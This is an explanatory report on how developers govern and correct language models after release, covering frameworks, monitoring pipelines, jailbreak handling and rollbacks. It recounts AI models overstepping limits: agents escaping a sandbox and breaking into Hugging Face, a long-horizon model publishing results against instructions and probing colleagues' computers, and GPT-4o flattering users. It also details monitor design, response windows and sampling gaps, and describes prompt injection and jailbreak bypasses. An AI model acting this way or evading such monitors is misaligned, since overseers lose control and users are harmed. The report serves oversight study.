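# Safety and security work added to language models after release, and how it is governed

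## What a release approval covers and what it leaves out

A language model is a neural network that produces text, and now also computer code and commands, in reply to what a user writes. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test a model before release, use the results to decide whether to release it, and publish a report on them. After release, they train the model further, put filters around it, rewrite its standing instructions, give it tools or take them away, and watch how people use it. Much of this is safety or security work that responds to faults or misuse nobody had noticed, or had thought important, before release. As a result, the system people use six months after an approval can differ a good deal from the one the developer approved.

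OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (the company's own employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and at each stage it judges whether the combined protections suffice. A released model has already passed the last of these reviews. This report covers changes made after that point and discusses training and internal use only for contrast.

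### How a deployed system is built

Building a language model starts with pretraining. The developer trains a network to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing, repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The result is the base model. It writes fluently but is not yet an assistant, so it may respond to a question with an answer or just with more questions.

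In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant by further adjusting its weights, using examples and feedback that favour following instructions, refusing certain requests or using tools well. An early case was InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning the base GPT-3 model to follow users' intentions. Developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the base model, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). A released model, or snapshot, is a fixed set of post-trained weights that the developer has made available.

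Users of a chatbot interact with a deployed system, which consists of the snapshot and the prompts, tools and other software around it. The developer's software first adds a system prompt before the user's question, a block of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. Routing may determine which model receives the request, based on its content or sender. A classifier, usually a smaller model, labels the request as allowed or suspect and can block it. If the request passes, the snapshot writes a reply, perhaps calling a tool such as a search engine and reading the results. Another classifier may check the reply before the user sees it, and monitoring software searches the logs for patterns that no single exchange would reveal.

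Every part of it can change after release. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the possible changes into three layers:

- **Model layer:** the weights themselves change, for example because the developer trains the snapshot further or stores its weights at lower numerical precision to save money.
- **System layer:** the weights stay put and something around them changes. A stricter classifier is a typical case; new tools, a revised system prompt and different routing also belong here.
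- **Surface layer:** the difference lies in the channel through which people reach the model. The chatbot may behave differently from the API (the interface that programmers use), or the provider may swap in another model partway through a conversation.

A product's name does not reliably show which model or safeguards a customer is getting. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of "deepseek-chat", an identifier that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has kept available since May 2024 while the model behind it moved through several versions. A developer can also sell the same snapshot under two sets of safeguards. Abraham and Bucknall, who score providers on how well they disclose model changes, define a "silent update" as a change that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not publicly disclose. Disclosure is separate from approval, since a company can review a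 change carefully without disclosing it, or announce a change that no safety reviewer has looked at.

### Two meanings of an unchanged base model

A developer who says the base model is unchanged may mean that it took the same pretrained network, or a snapshot descended from it, and trained it further. This produces a new snapshot in which any of the weights may have changed. The developer may also mean that all the weights are the same and only what surrounds the model is different. Both descriptions are accurate, but they have very different consequences for the tests behind the original approval.

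Suppose that before release a developer established three things about a chatbot: it could not give a novice much help with a biological weapon, it refused nearly all of a set of dangerous requests, and the classifiers caught most of the rest. If the developer then makes the classifiers stricter and changes nothing else, the findings about capability and refusals still hold because the weights have not changed. Only the classifier test needs repeating. If the developer instead trains the snapshot further, say to make its tone friendlier, none of the findings carries over automatically. Refusals may have changed even though the training did not target them, and the old classifier results came from the old model's outputs. The capability finding probably still holds after a small amount of training on tone, but the developer has not measured this on the new snapshot.

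The way developers test capabilities is an argument for letting the findings carry over. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model plan, call tools and try again). They do this to find out what a determined adversary could get out of the model. Further training that only teaches the model to refuse more should leave the result valid, because the result didn't depend on refusals.

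A release test can become outdated even if the model's weights don't change. OpenAI treats any one-time capability test as a lower bound because scaffolds and techniques keep improving, so the same weights can do more next year than they did in the test. Adding a tool can have the same effect immediately. The test's findings still hold for the same weights under the same conditions, but a new tool changes those conditions.

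### What an approval consists of

A release approval depends on a safety framework, a system card and a decision by a person or body with the authority to make it.

The safety framework is the developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and which protections it then requires. Companies began to publish such rules in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. All twelve contain measures against misuse of a deployed model and some form of accountability. Nine specify when or how often the company must evaluate its models; those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA do not. This omission is serious for changes made after release, because without a timetable the company has no set occasion to test the model again.

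OpenAI's framework tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It concerns only severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has a High threshold and a Critical one. Before a covered deployment, staff run automated tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a threshold, a Safeguards Report follows, which sets out how the harm could come about, the protection against each route, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. The company therefore approves certain capabilities in combination with certain safeguards, and a change to either means the reasoning needs at least a second look.

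What a release requires can depend on whether the model meets a threshold. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classed its Astra model as the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which meant it needed stronger safeguards than any earlier model.

The system card is the public report on a model's tests and safeguards at the time of release. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for deploying. If a model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI also commits to publishing information about its safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this. Because the card describes the system on a particular date, it can be accurate and still not match the system users have later.

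At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. Anthropic's process is different. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July of that year, includes periodic risk reports and provisions for outside review. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, must both approve the report when a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk the company adds to what already exists.

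These decisions sometimes go against release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). A test of raw capability would not have found these faults of conduct. An approval can therefore depend on behaviour that further training might change, as well as on the capability thresholds.

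### Three ways to fall outside the original charter

Applied to a released model, "original charter" means the documents and mandates under which the developer released it: the framework, the system card and the tests behind it, and the powers of whoever approved the release. The phrase is not an established term in AI governance. OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a statement of the company's principles, not about any particular release. Later work can fall outside a model's original charter because nobody tested the change, the framework's triggers do not cover it, or nobody is responsible for approving it.

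One small case can test all three. A developer released a chatbot that answered from its weights alone. Six months later, the developer connected the same model snapshot to a browser that opens live web pages.

Tests run before a browser was added to a model may still cover some of what the browser lets it do. OpenAI aims its capability tests at the most an adversary could extract, and its biological tests already look at how well a system works with relevant tools, including for ordering materials over the internet. A developer that tested this way has some basis for claiming that its capability findings still hold with the browser. Its findings about safeguards are less likely to hold. A web page can contain text written to pass for an instruction to the model, which is called prompt injection, and testers had no reason to try this on a chatbot that never read strangers' pages. The browser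 can also leak a user's data through the addresses the model opens. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a voluntary code from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, encourages developers to renew their governance process after a "significantly enhanced update", and gives as an example a connection to live databases that greatly expands a model's knowledge. By that standard, adding a browser calls for a new review even though the model's weights have not changed.

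The Preparedness Framework applies to a new or updated deployment only if there is a plausible chance that it reaches a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI gives "significant new features" as an example, provided that they make the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable. A browser is arguably a significant feature, but the framework does not apply if the worst likely outcome is that a hostile page tricks the chatbot into revealing someone's private correspondence, because that harm, though real, is nowhere near thousands of deaths.

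Further training is filtered in a similar way. Incremental updates are covered if they bring unexpectedly significant increases in capability, but somebody has to measure an update to find such an increase. Under a footnote, models fine-tuned from one that did not cross the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The footnote does not exempt models fine-tuned from one that did cross it. An update that makes a chatbot flatter its users more may not raise capability at all, so it could fall outside these rules.

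OpenAI's second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a wider reach. The company wrote it to meet Californian and European law, and it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating its model report, the risk documentation it keeps for regulators, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. Its examples are further post-training that materially changes capabilities, integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. A browser is plainly an integration, so the question is whether the added risk is material. Abraham and Bucknall complain that governance frameworks use words such as "material" and "substantial" without clearly defining when a change requires disclosure or a new evaluation. The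 complaint seems fair in this case, because two careful reviewers could both follow the text and still disagree about the browser.

The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model when that is unclear. Once the company has judged the browser to be out of scope, though, the framework doesn't make anyone responsible for checking whether the reasoning behind the release still holds. Someone does approve the browser as a piece of software, because OpenAI requires change management for High-capability models. Under this security practice, staff must authorise, document, test and approve every modification to systems and applications, and be able to roll it back. The practice leaves open whether the person approving the browser also considers how the model will behave with it.

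The same gap can affect a correction. Suppose the browser causes trouble and an engineer wants to withdraw it the same evening. The framework's fast track to the Safety Advisory Group is only for rapidly developing risks of severe harm, so for a lesser harm the engineer has to rely on whatever other procedures the company has.

These gaps can occur independently. A team can test a browser thoroughly but have no authority to approve it, or a committee with that authority can approve it based on tests that never involved a web page. The documents also change while a model is in use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. A developer may therefore correct a model under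 different rules from those that applied at its release.

### What only deployment taught

A more thorough approval would narrow these gaps, but experience suggests that it would not close them. In March 2022, nearly two years after opening GPT-3 to outside developers, OpenAI described what it had learned from deployment that research alone would not have shown. It had prepared above all for influence operations, meaning organised attempts to sway opinion with misleading content. It then detected and stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. Academic benchmarks often did not reflect the misuse it saw, so it built its own tests and classifiers. It had also capped the length of outputs to hinder the mass production of propaganda, but a pilot study indicated that the caps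 had little effect on policy violations. Since then developers have adopted formal frameworks with thresholds and named decision-makers, and OpenAI plans for monitoring after release instead of improvising it. OpenAI has also changed how it handles influence operations. In 2025 it took persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, leaving it to usage policies and investigations of misuse. Its framework for regulators now includes harmful manipulation as a risk, but the company says there that monitoring after deployment may deal with it better than any evaluation beforehand.

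## Monitoring a released model and choosing a correction

A developer may first learn of a possible fault in a released model from an automated monitor or an email from someone outside the company. Staff then have to work out whether the fault is real and how serious it is, and choose a proportionate correction. Their options depend heavily on what the company prepared earlier, including which logs it keeps, who is on call at night, and whether it knows who its users are.

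### Where the first sign comes from

Automated monitors check far more traffic than people could, but they are built to detect the kinds of problems their designers anticipated. The other sources can also reveal problems that nobody anticipated.

Users can report faults, but a dissatisfied user may leave without complaining. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a way to learn from these users. A reasoning model reads real conversations, picks out places where the user seemed disappointed with the model, and tries to diagnose what went wrong, even if the user didn't notice a problem. This should work well for faults that leave users worse off. It is much less likely to detect a user who is getting the dangerous help he asked for, because he has no reason to be disappointed.

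Threat investigators look for that second kind of user by following accounts and groups instead of single requests. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes OpenAI's investigations of coordinated attempts to train a rival model on its models' outputs without permission. Many of the requests behind such an attempt can look harmless individually. Investigators also look outside the product. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, says that the company pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets. These firms look for leaked access keys and for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.

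A bug bounty pays outsiders to find faults and report them privately. Anthropic's bounty offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. The company estimated that a skilled person might need 50 hours to find a good one, so the top prize would work out to $520 an hour. The bounty stops working if jailbreaks sell for more elsewhere, so Anthropic also planned to look for signs of such sales.

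Other researchers test models without an invitation, and regulators may hear of their results before the developer has dealt with them. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, one of which, METR, will assess its monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the same week, and that the state's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". Developers learn of problems slowly through lawsuits, but a government order can arrive without warning, as one did for Anthropic three days after a launch in June 2026.

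### Blocking, reading logs and following a session

A monitor that blocks in real time sits between the user and the model. It has to check each exchange quickly and with little computation, since every user waits for it. If it correctly flags a harmful answer, the user never sees that answer.

Log review happens after the user has received the answer, so it can use a larger model and take longer. Anthropic says that its offline monitors can outperform its real-time ones for this reason. The developer can still close the account, learn about a jailbreak that people are using, and measure how often such misuse happens. Log review therefore suits cases where a person would need the model's help for weeks, but a single dangerous recipe has to be blocked before the user sees it.

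Neither method works well for an agent, a model that carries out a long task by taking many actions with tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that checks the session as it unfolds for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary, and can pause the work. Unlike log review, this can stop the harm before it is complete if the task takes long enough.

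Session review requires access to a lot of private material. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor for its employees' standard coding agents reviews the entire conversation, including the model's reasoning and whatever its tools returned. People see only the interactions that look problematic. Less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic, mostly in unusual or local set-ups, goes unmonitored. Employees using a company tool probably expect some supervision, but a customer who has given an agent access to his email may not expect a second model to read it.

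### A cheap check, then investigators, then people

OpenAI used to concentrate its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest runs of reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and its weights shift towards whatever scored well. It did not monitor other runs in which models used tools. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* noted that the public had no access to the versions being tested. OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on those tests, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI*.

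OpenAI announced a wider system the next month in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and gave more detail in October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system uses little computing power on most activity and progressively more on activity that looks suspicious.

The check that needs the least computation uses activation probes, small classifiers applied to the numbers inside the network as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, unauthorised actions or attempts to manipulate a test. If it finds any, an investigating agent goes through the history and can run code in a sandbox to check the evidence. One kind of investigator looks for security incidents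 that someone may have to stop, and the other looks for behaviour that researchers ought to study. On sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records to determine whether to alert a person.

OpenAI doesn't yet know how well the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sends activity from its largest reinforcement learning runs and from employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, to the reviewing model without using the probes.

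In August OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Pausing by default is sensible for a training run that the company can resume the next day.

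Response time is measured from when the system raises a concern, which may be some time after the agent did anything wrong. On the largest training runs and internal Codex traffic, the reviewer checks at the end of each turn, or when an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. If a check, an alert and a human decision each took the full 30 minutes, an agent could continue for 90 minutes.

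In practice OpenAI has sometimes been quicker. During a training run in September, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The correction took much longer. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese news site IT之家.

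OpenAI also replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity with the new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, over 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the monitors, and Diario TI found no published independent validation.

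OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights. So for every five units of computing used to run a monitored model, the company uses about one more to monitor it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which isn't quite right because monitoring takes a sixth of the combined total in this example, and the figure excludes any computing that OpenAI doesn't monitor. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers.

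### Which of these rules reach released products

The August rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. After deciding on 7 August that its Astra model, which was not yet on sale, might have critical hacking capabilities, OpenAI extended the rule to all use of Astra with tools. None of this guarantees that someone will look into a ChatGPT user's session within half an hour.

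By October OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra, most workloads for models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal Codex traffic. It monitored only part of its customers' use, with adjustments, according to Diario TI. The guidelines it published in September are narrower. They apply only to reinforcement learning, and the company said they do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

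In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If the service fails, research jobs get no model output. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), released products run on separate, more centralised infrastructure that already had its own means of taking models down. The 35-second figure therefore does not indicate how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a product.

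OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to released products, but only for severe harms, and its safeguard requirements set no deadline for responding to an alert. For a model at the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also sufficiently reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

There is a reasonable case for monitoring research agents more closely than chatbots. A research agent may run for days inside the company's own network without the safeguards that customers get, while the main worry about a chatbot is what people will ask it for. Internal use by employees falls in between. According to IT之家, OpenAI relies more on the model's training, system-level protections and real-time monitoring once employees connect a model to the internet, Slack and the company's code. But customers now have agents that can do many of the same things, and the case for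 monitoring those agents less closely is much less convincing.

### How rare harm affects the alerts

Harmful sessions are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a product handles 10 million sessions in a month and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A reviewing model then reads every flagged session and keeps 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones.

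| Monitor | Sessions it reads | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 10,000,000 | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Reviewing model | about 10,100 | 85 or 86 | about 100 | about 46% |

The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless session in a thousand, but there are nearly 10 million harmless sessions, so false alerts outnumber real ones by more than a hundred to one. After the reviewing model filters the alerts, about 46% of those left are real. The classifier misses 5 harmful sessions and the reviewing model discards another 9 or 10, so 14 or 15 go unnoticed.

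The calculation assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently, so the reviewer is no more likely than usual to flag a harmless session when the classifier has wrongly flagged it. This is optimistic, because both might well flag a student's homework on computer viruses. If the reviewer kept 10% of the false alerts instead of 1%, about 1,000 would remain, and only 8% of all remaining alerts would be real. Two monitors built by the same team from the same examples are especially likely to make the same mistakes. A developer can check for shared mistakes by having people label a sample of the sessions each monitor flagged and passed.

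Monitoring affects users' privacy at every stage but takes staff time only at the last. Software reads all 10 million sessions, mostly with a small model that looks for a few patterns. The reviewing model then reads about 10,100 in full. If staff read only the sessions that remain after this review, they read about 186, of which about 100 belong to users who did nothing wrong. At ten minutes each, this takes 31 hours a month. Without the reviewing model, staff would need nearly 1,700 hours, and strangers would read the conversations of 10,000 innocent users.

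Random sampling requires a lot of review at this scale. If the developer also sent the reviewer 5% of the sessions that the classifier had passed, as OpenAI does with its probes on some traffic, the reviewer would have to read about 500,000 more sessions, which would include an average of 0.25 harmful ones. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer would also raise about 5,000 more false alerts, which is a good reason to have another automated investigator check them before a person does. Sampling is useful for learning what kinds of cases the classifier misses, but it would catch very few of them.

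The share of alerts that are real also limits what a developer can fairly do automatically. If the developer banned everyone behind the 186 remaining alerts, more than half of those bans would be mistakes. Pausing a session or sending one request to a weaker model does much less damage when the monitor is wrong, so the developer can take these steps on weaker evidence.

### How Anthropic's response times changed

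In its 2025 report, Anthropic sorted its responses by how long they took. It could often adjust the classifiers in 1 to 10 days. An attack that revealed a more basic weakness might need a new kind of defence, which could take weeks or months. If the company learned of a change that could materially weaken the report's argument, its Responsible Scaling Officer had 30 days to investigate and act.

In one test, Anthropic had a language model write variations on known jailbreaks and trained a new classifier on them. This took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluation took another hour or two, but putting the classifier into production could still take days. The success rate of attacks collected later fell from 11% to 0.53%, while the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

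The company accepted some exposure in the meantime, expecting a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This was defensible only because the company assumed the attacker was a non-expert who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. Closing the jailbreak within a few days would interrupt that work. Such exposure is far harder to justify for hacking, where a single working exploit can do harm the same day.

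By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's models were very good at hacking, and the company had begun to sort its responses to jailbreaks by severity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring a jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic said it would begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a new programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security faults. It promised to notify relevant government officials of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for testing.

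In June 2026 the scale was still a draft that Anthropic was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The 2025 report had already listed factors that determined the response to a jailbreak, including how good and how widely known it was, the resources needed, and the effect on legitimate users. The new score leaves out the last two, which makes sense for a measure of severity, but someone still has to weigh them before choosing a correction.

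### The range of corrections

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out the choices more fully for catastrophic risks that pre-release tests missed or that arose later, such as when users find a new way to get more out of a model. It covers only models that people reach through the developer's own service. Most of these restrictions cannot be enforced once anyone can download the weights.

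They divide the corrections into five groups, from limits on particular users to complete withdrawal of the model. The preparation and drawbacks listed below for each correction come partly from their discussion and partly from how the correction works.

| Correction | Preparation it needs | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Users:** block particular people or groups, or admit only approved ones | Reliable identification; data from companies whose own customers use the model | Innocent members of a group lose access, and a blocked person may open another account |
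| **Frequency:** cap prompts, tool calls, users or applications | Usage limits that staff can change quickly, and a list of customers who need exemptions | It slows misuse that needs volume, but one dangerous answer may take only one prompt |
| **Capabilities and features:** filter outputs, shorten the model's working memory, reset sessions or limit autonomy | Filters and settings that staff have already tested | Everyone gets a worse product, and training a model to refuse does not remove what it knows |
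| **Uses:** forbid high-stakes applications, restrict tools or offer a narrower model | A clear usage policy and knowledge of what customers are doing | Enforcement is hard when the developer can't see the finished application |
| **Withdrawal:** take the model off the market, switch it off, destroy it or bar its return until an independent review | Substitutes for critical customers, suitable contracts and someone with authority to decide | Customers' software may stop working, sometimes dangerously, and competitors may gain |

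A developer can combine these. It might lower the hourly limit for everyone except an emergency service, or stop customers from fine-tuning a model while keeping it on sale. Exemptions also carry a risk. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company considers keeping a dangerous model available to trusted customers, but withdraws it for everyone after realising that attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

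Some preparation applies to every correction. The authors recommend deciding in advance what will trigger a response and who may order it, and stating in customer contracts that the developer may impose restrictions. They suggest that a security operations centre, a team that typically works around the clock, could handle the work. Some triggers can be automatic, particularly for failures that spread quickly. Others should be manual, since people may notice problems for which nobody has set a threshold.

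The strongest objection to withdrawing a model is that other people have come to depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica after three days, so few people had come to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as customers build them into more of their software. A careful company also bears the cost of withdrawal alone if its competitors keep their models available. They think regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be necessary to offset this. Their argument is fairly persuasive for a complete shutdown but weaker for a small restriction that a developer can apply and reverse the same day, which is a good reason to prepare small restrictions properly.

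### Pausing the long-horizon model

OpenAI tried several of these corrections on a model it had not released. It had trained the model to work by itself for very long periods and let some employees use it under monitoring. The model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. In one case it posted its results on a public website, although it had been instructed to share them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly took the posting down, but by then other people had used the method in their own work.

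OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions, and added the session monitor described above. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing. In O'Brien's terms, these steps were a temporary withdrawal, followed by a change to the model's behaviour and a limit on its autonomy.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity, but it gave no figures for either. In one missed case, the model tried, without a good reason, to get into computers assigned to other employees. It failed, but not everyone would call the attempt minor. A replay is also an imperfect test because the model may not act the same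 way twice.

OpenAI then restored limited internal access. In July 2026 it reported that several weeks had passed without a serious circumvention. OpenAI's preparation made the pause about as easy as it could be, since few people had access, the company was monitoring them, and no outside customer depended on the model. Withdrawing the same model from millions of paying users would have been much harder.

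The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account, but objected to the repair. He argued that a model that will ignore restrictions to finish a task has a basic fault, and that catching its attempts one by one would leave that fault in place while the model got better at avoiding the monitor. OpenAI changed the model's training, and it says that improving results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But tests built from past incidents mainly show whether the developer has fixed the faults it already knows about. That evidence supports the limited, closely monitored access that OpenAI restored, but not a general release with the monitor switched off.

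If the monitor pauses a session, the user can examine what happened and tell the model to continue. This keeps false alarms from blocking useful work, but it leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished. The August system for critical security alerts instead brings in the safety and security teams.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later. Anthropic said it suspended the model because of a US government order.

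Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two products built on the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations doing defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either product.

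The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and applied even to its own foreign employees, according to the company's first statement, which Willison (2026) quoted the next day. The letter did not detail the government's security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

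In the 2023 paper's terms, the government had ordered a limit on a group of users. Anthropic lacked the identity checks to enforce it, so it had to withdraw the product. Few companies would have prepared to sort their customers by nationality within hours, and it's debatable whether they should. But the case shows that a company unprepared to carry out a narrow restriction may have to shut its product down completely.

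On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for an approved list of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored that model worldwide on 1 July. Customers were without Fable 5 for about 18 days, which Bove (2026) rounded down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic did not think the bypass was serious. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The bypass would score low on the first of Anthropic's proposed measures of severity because it gave an attacker little that was not already available. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. It reports that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old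 and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That supports Anthropic's view of the safeguards in general but doesn't settle how serious this bypass was. The two sides had no agreed scale for severity, which could have helped them resolve the question faster.

The company also corrected the product by training a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure is weak evidence of how well it would block a new technique. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user still gets some help. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

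## Further training, instructions and filters

Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 did not change the model itself. A developer can also train the model further, rewrite its system prompt or attach a learned "patch" to its input. Researchers have tried the patch method on small open models. A new system prompt can reach every user within hours, while retraining can take weeks. The quick methods are attractive in an emergency, but they make it easy to release a change without testing it properly.

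### Training the model again

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Staff fine-tune a base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then use reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies. Separate signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The developer sets each signal's weight, so adding a signal can weaken the influence of the others.

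A retrained model of the same size costs about as much to run as the old one, but the developer pays for the training and the tests that follow. The developer can undo the change by restoring the previous snapshot, if it has kept that snapshot ready. The main drawback is that retraining can have side effects, which the developer may not notice before release unless it has tests for them.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act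 on impulse.

OpenAI's automated tests before the launch generally looked good, and people in a small A/B test, which compares how users respond to different versions, seemed to like the new model. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Some experienced staff who talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched it. The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured the same kind of approval that the new training had rewarded.

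OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced some of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable, and it removed the faulty training along with any improvements from the update.

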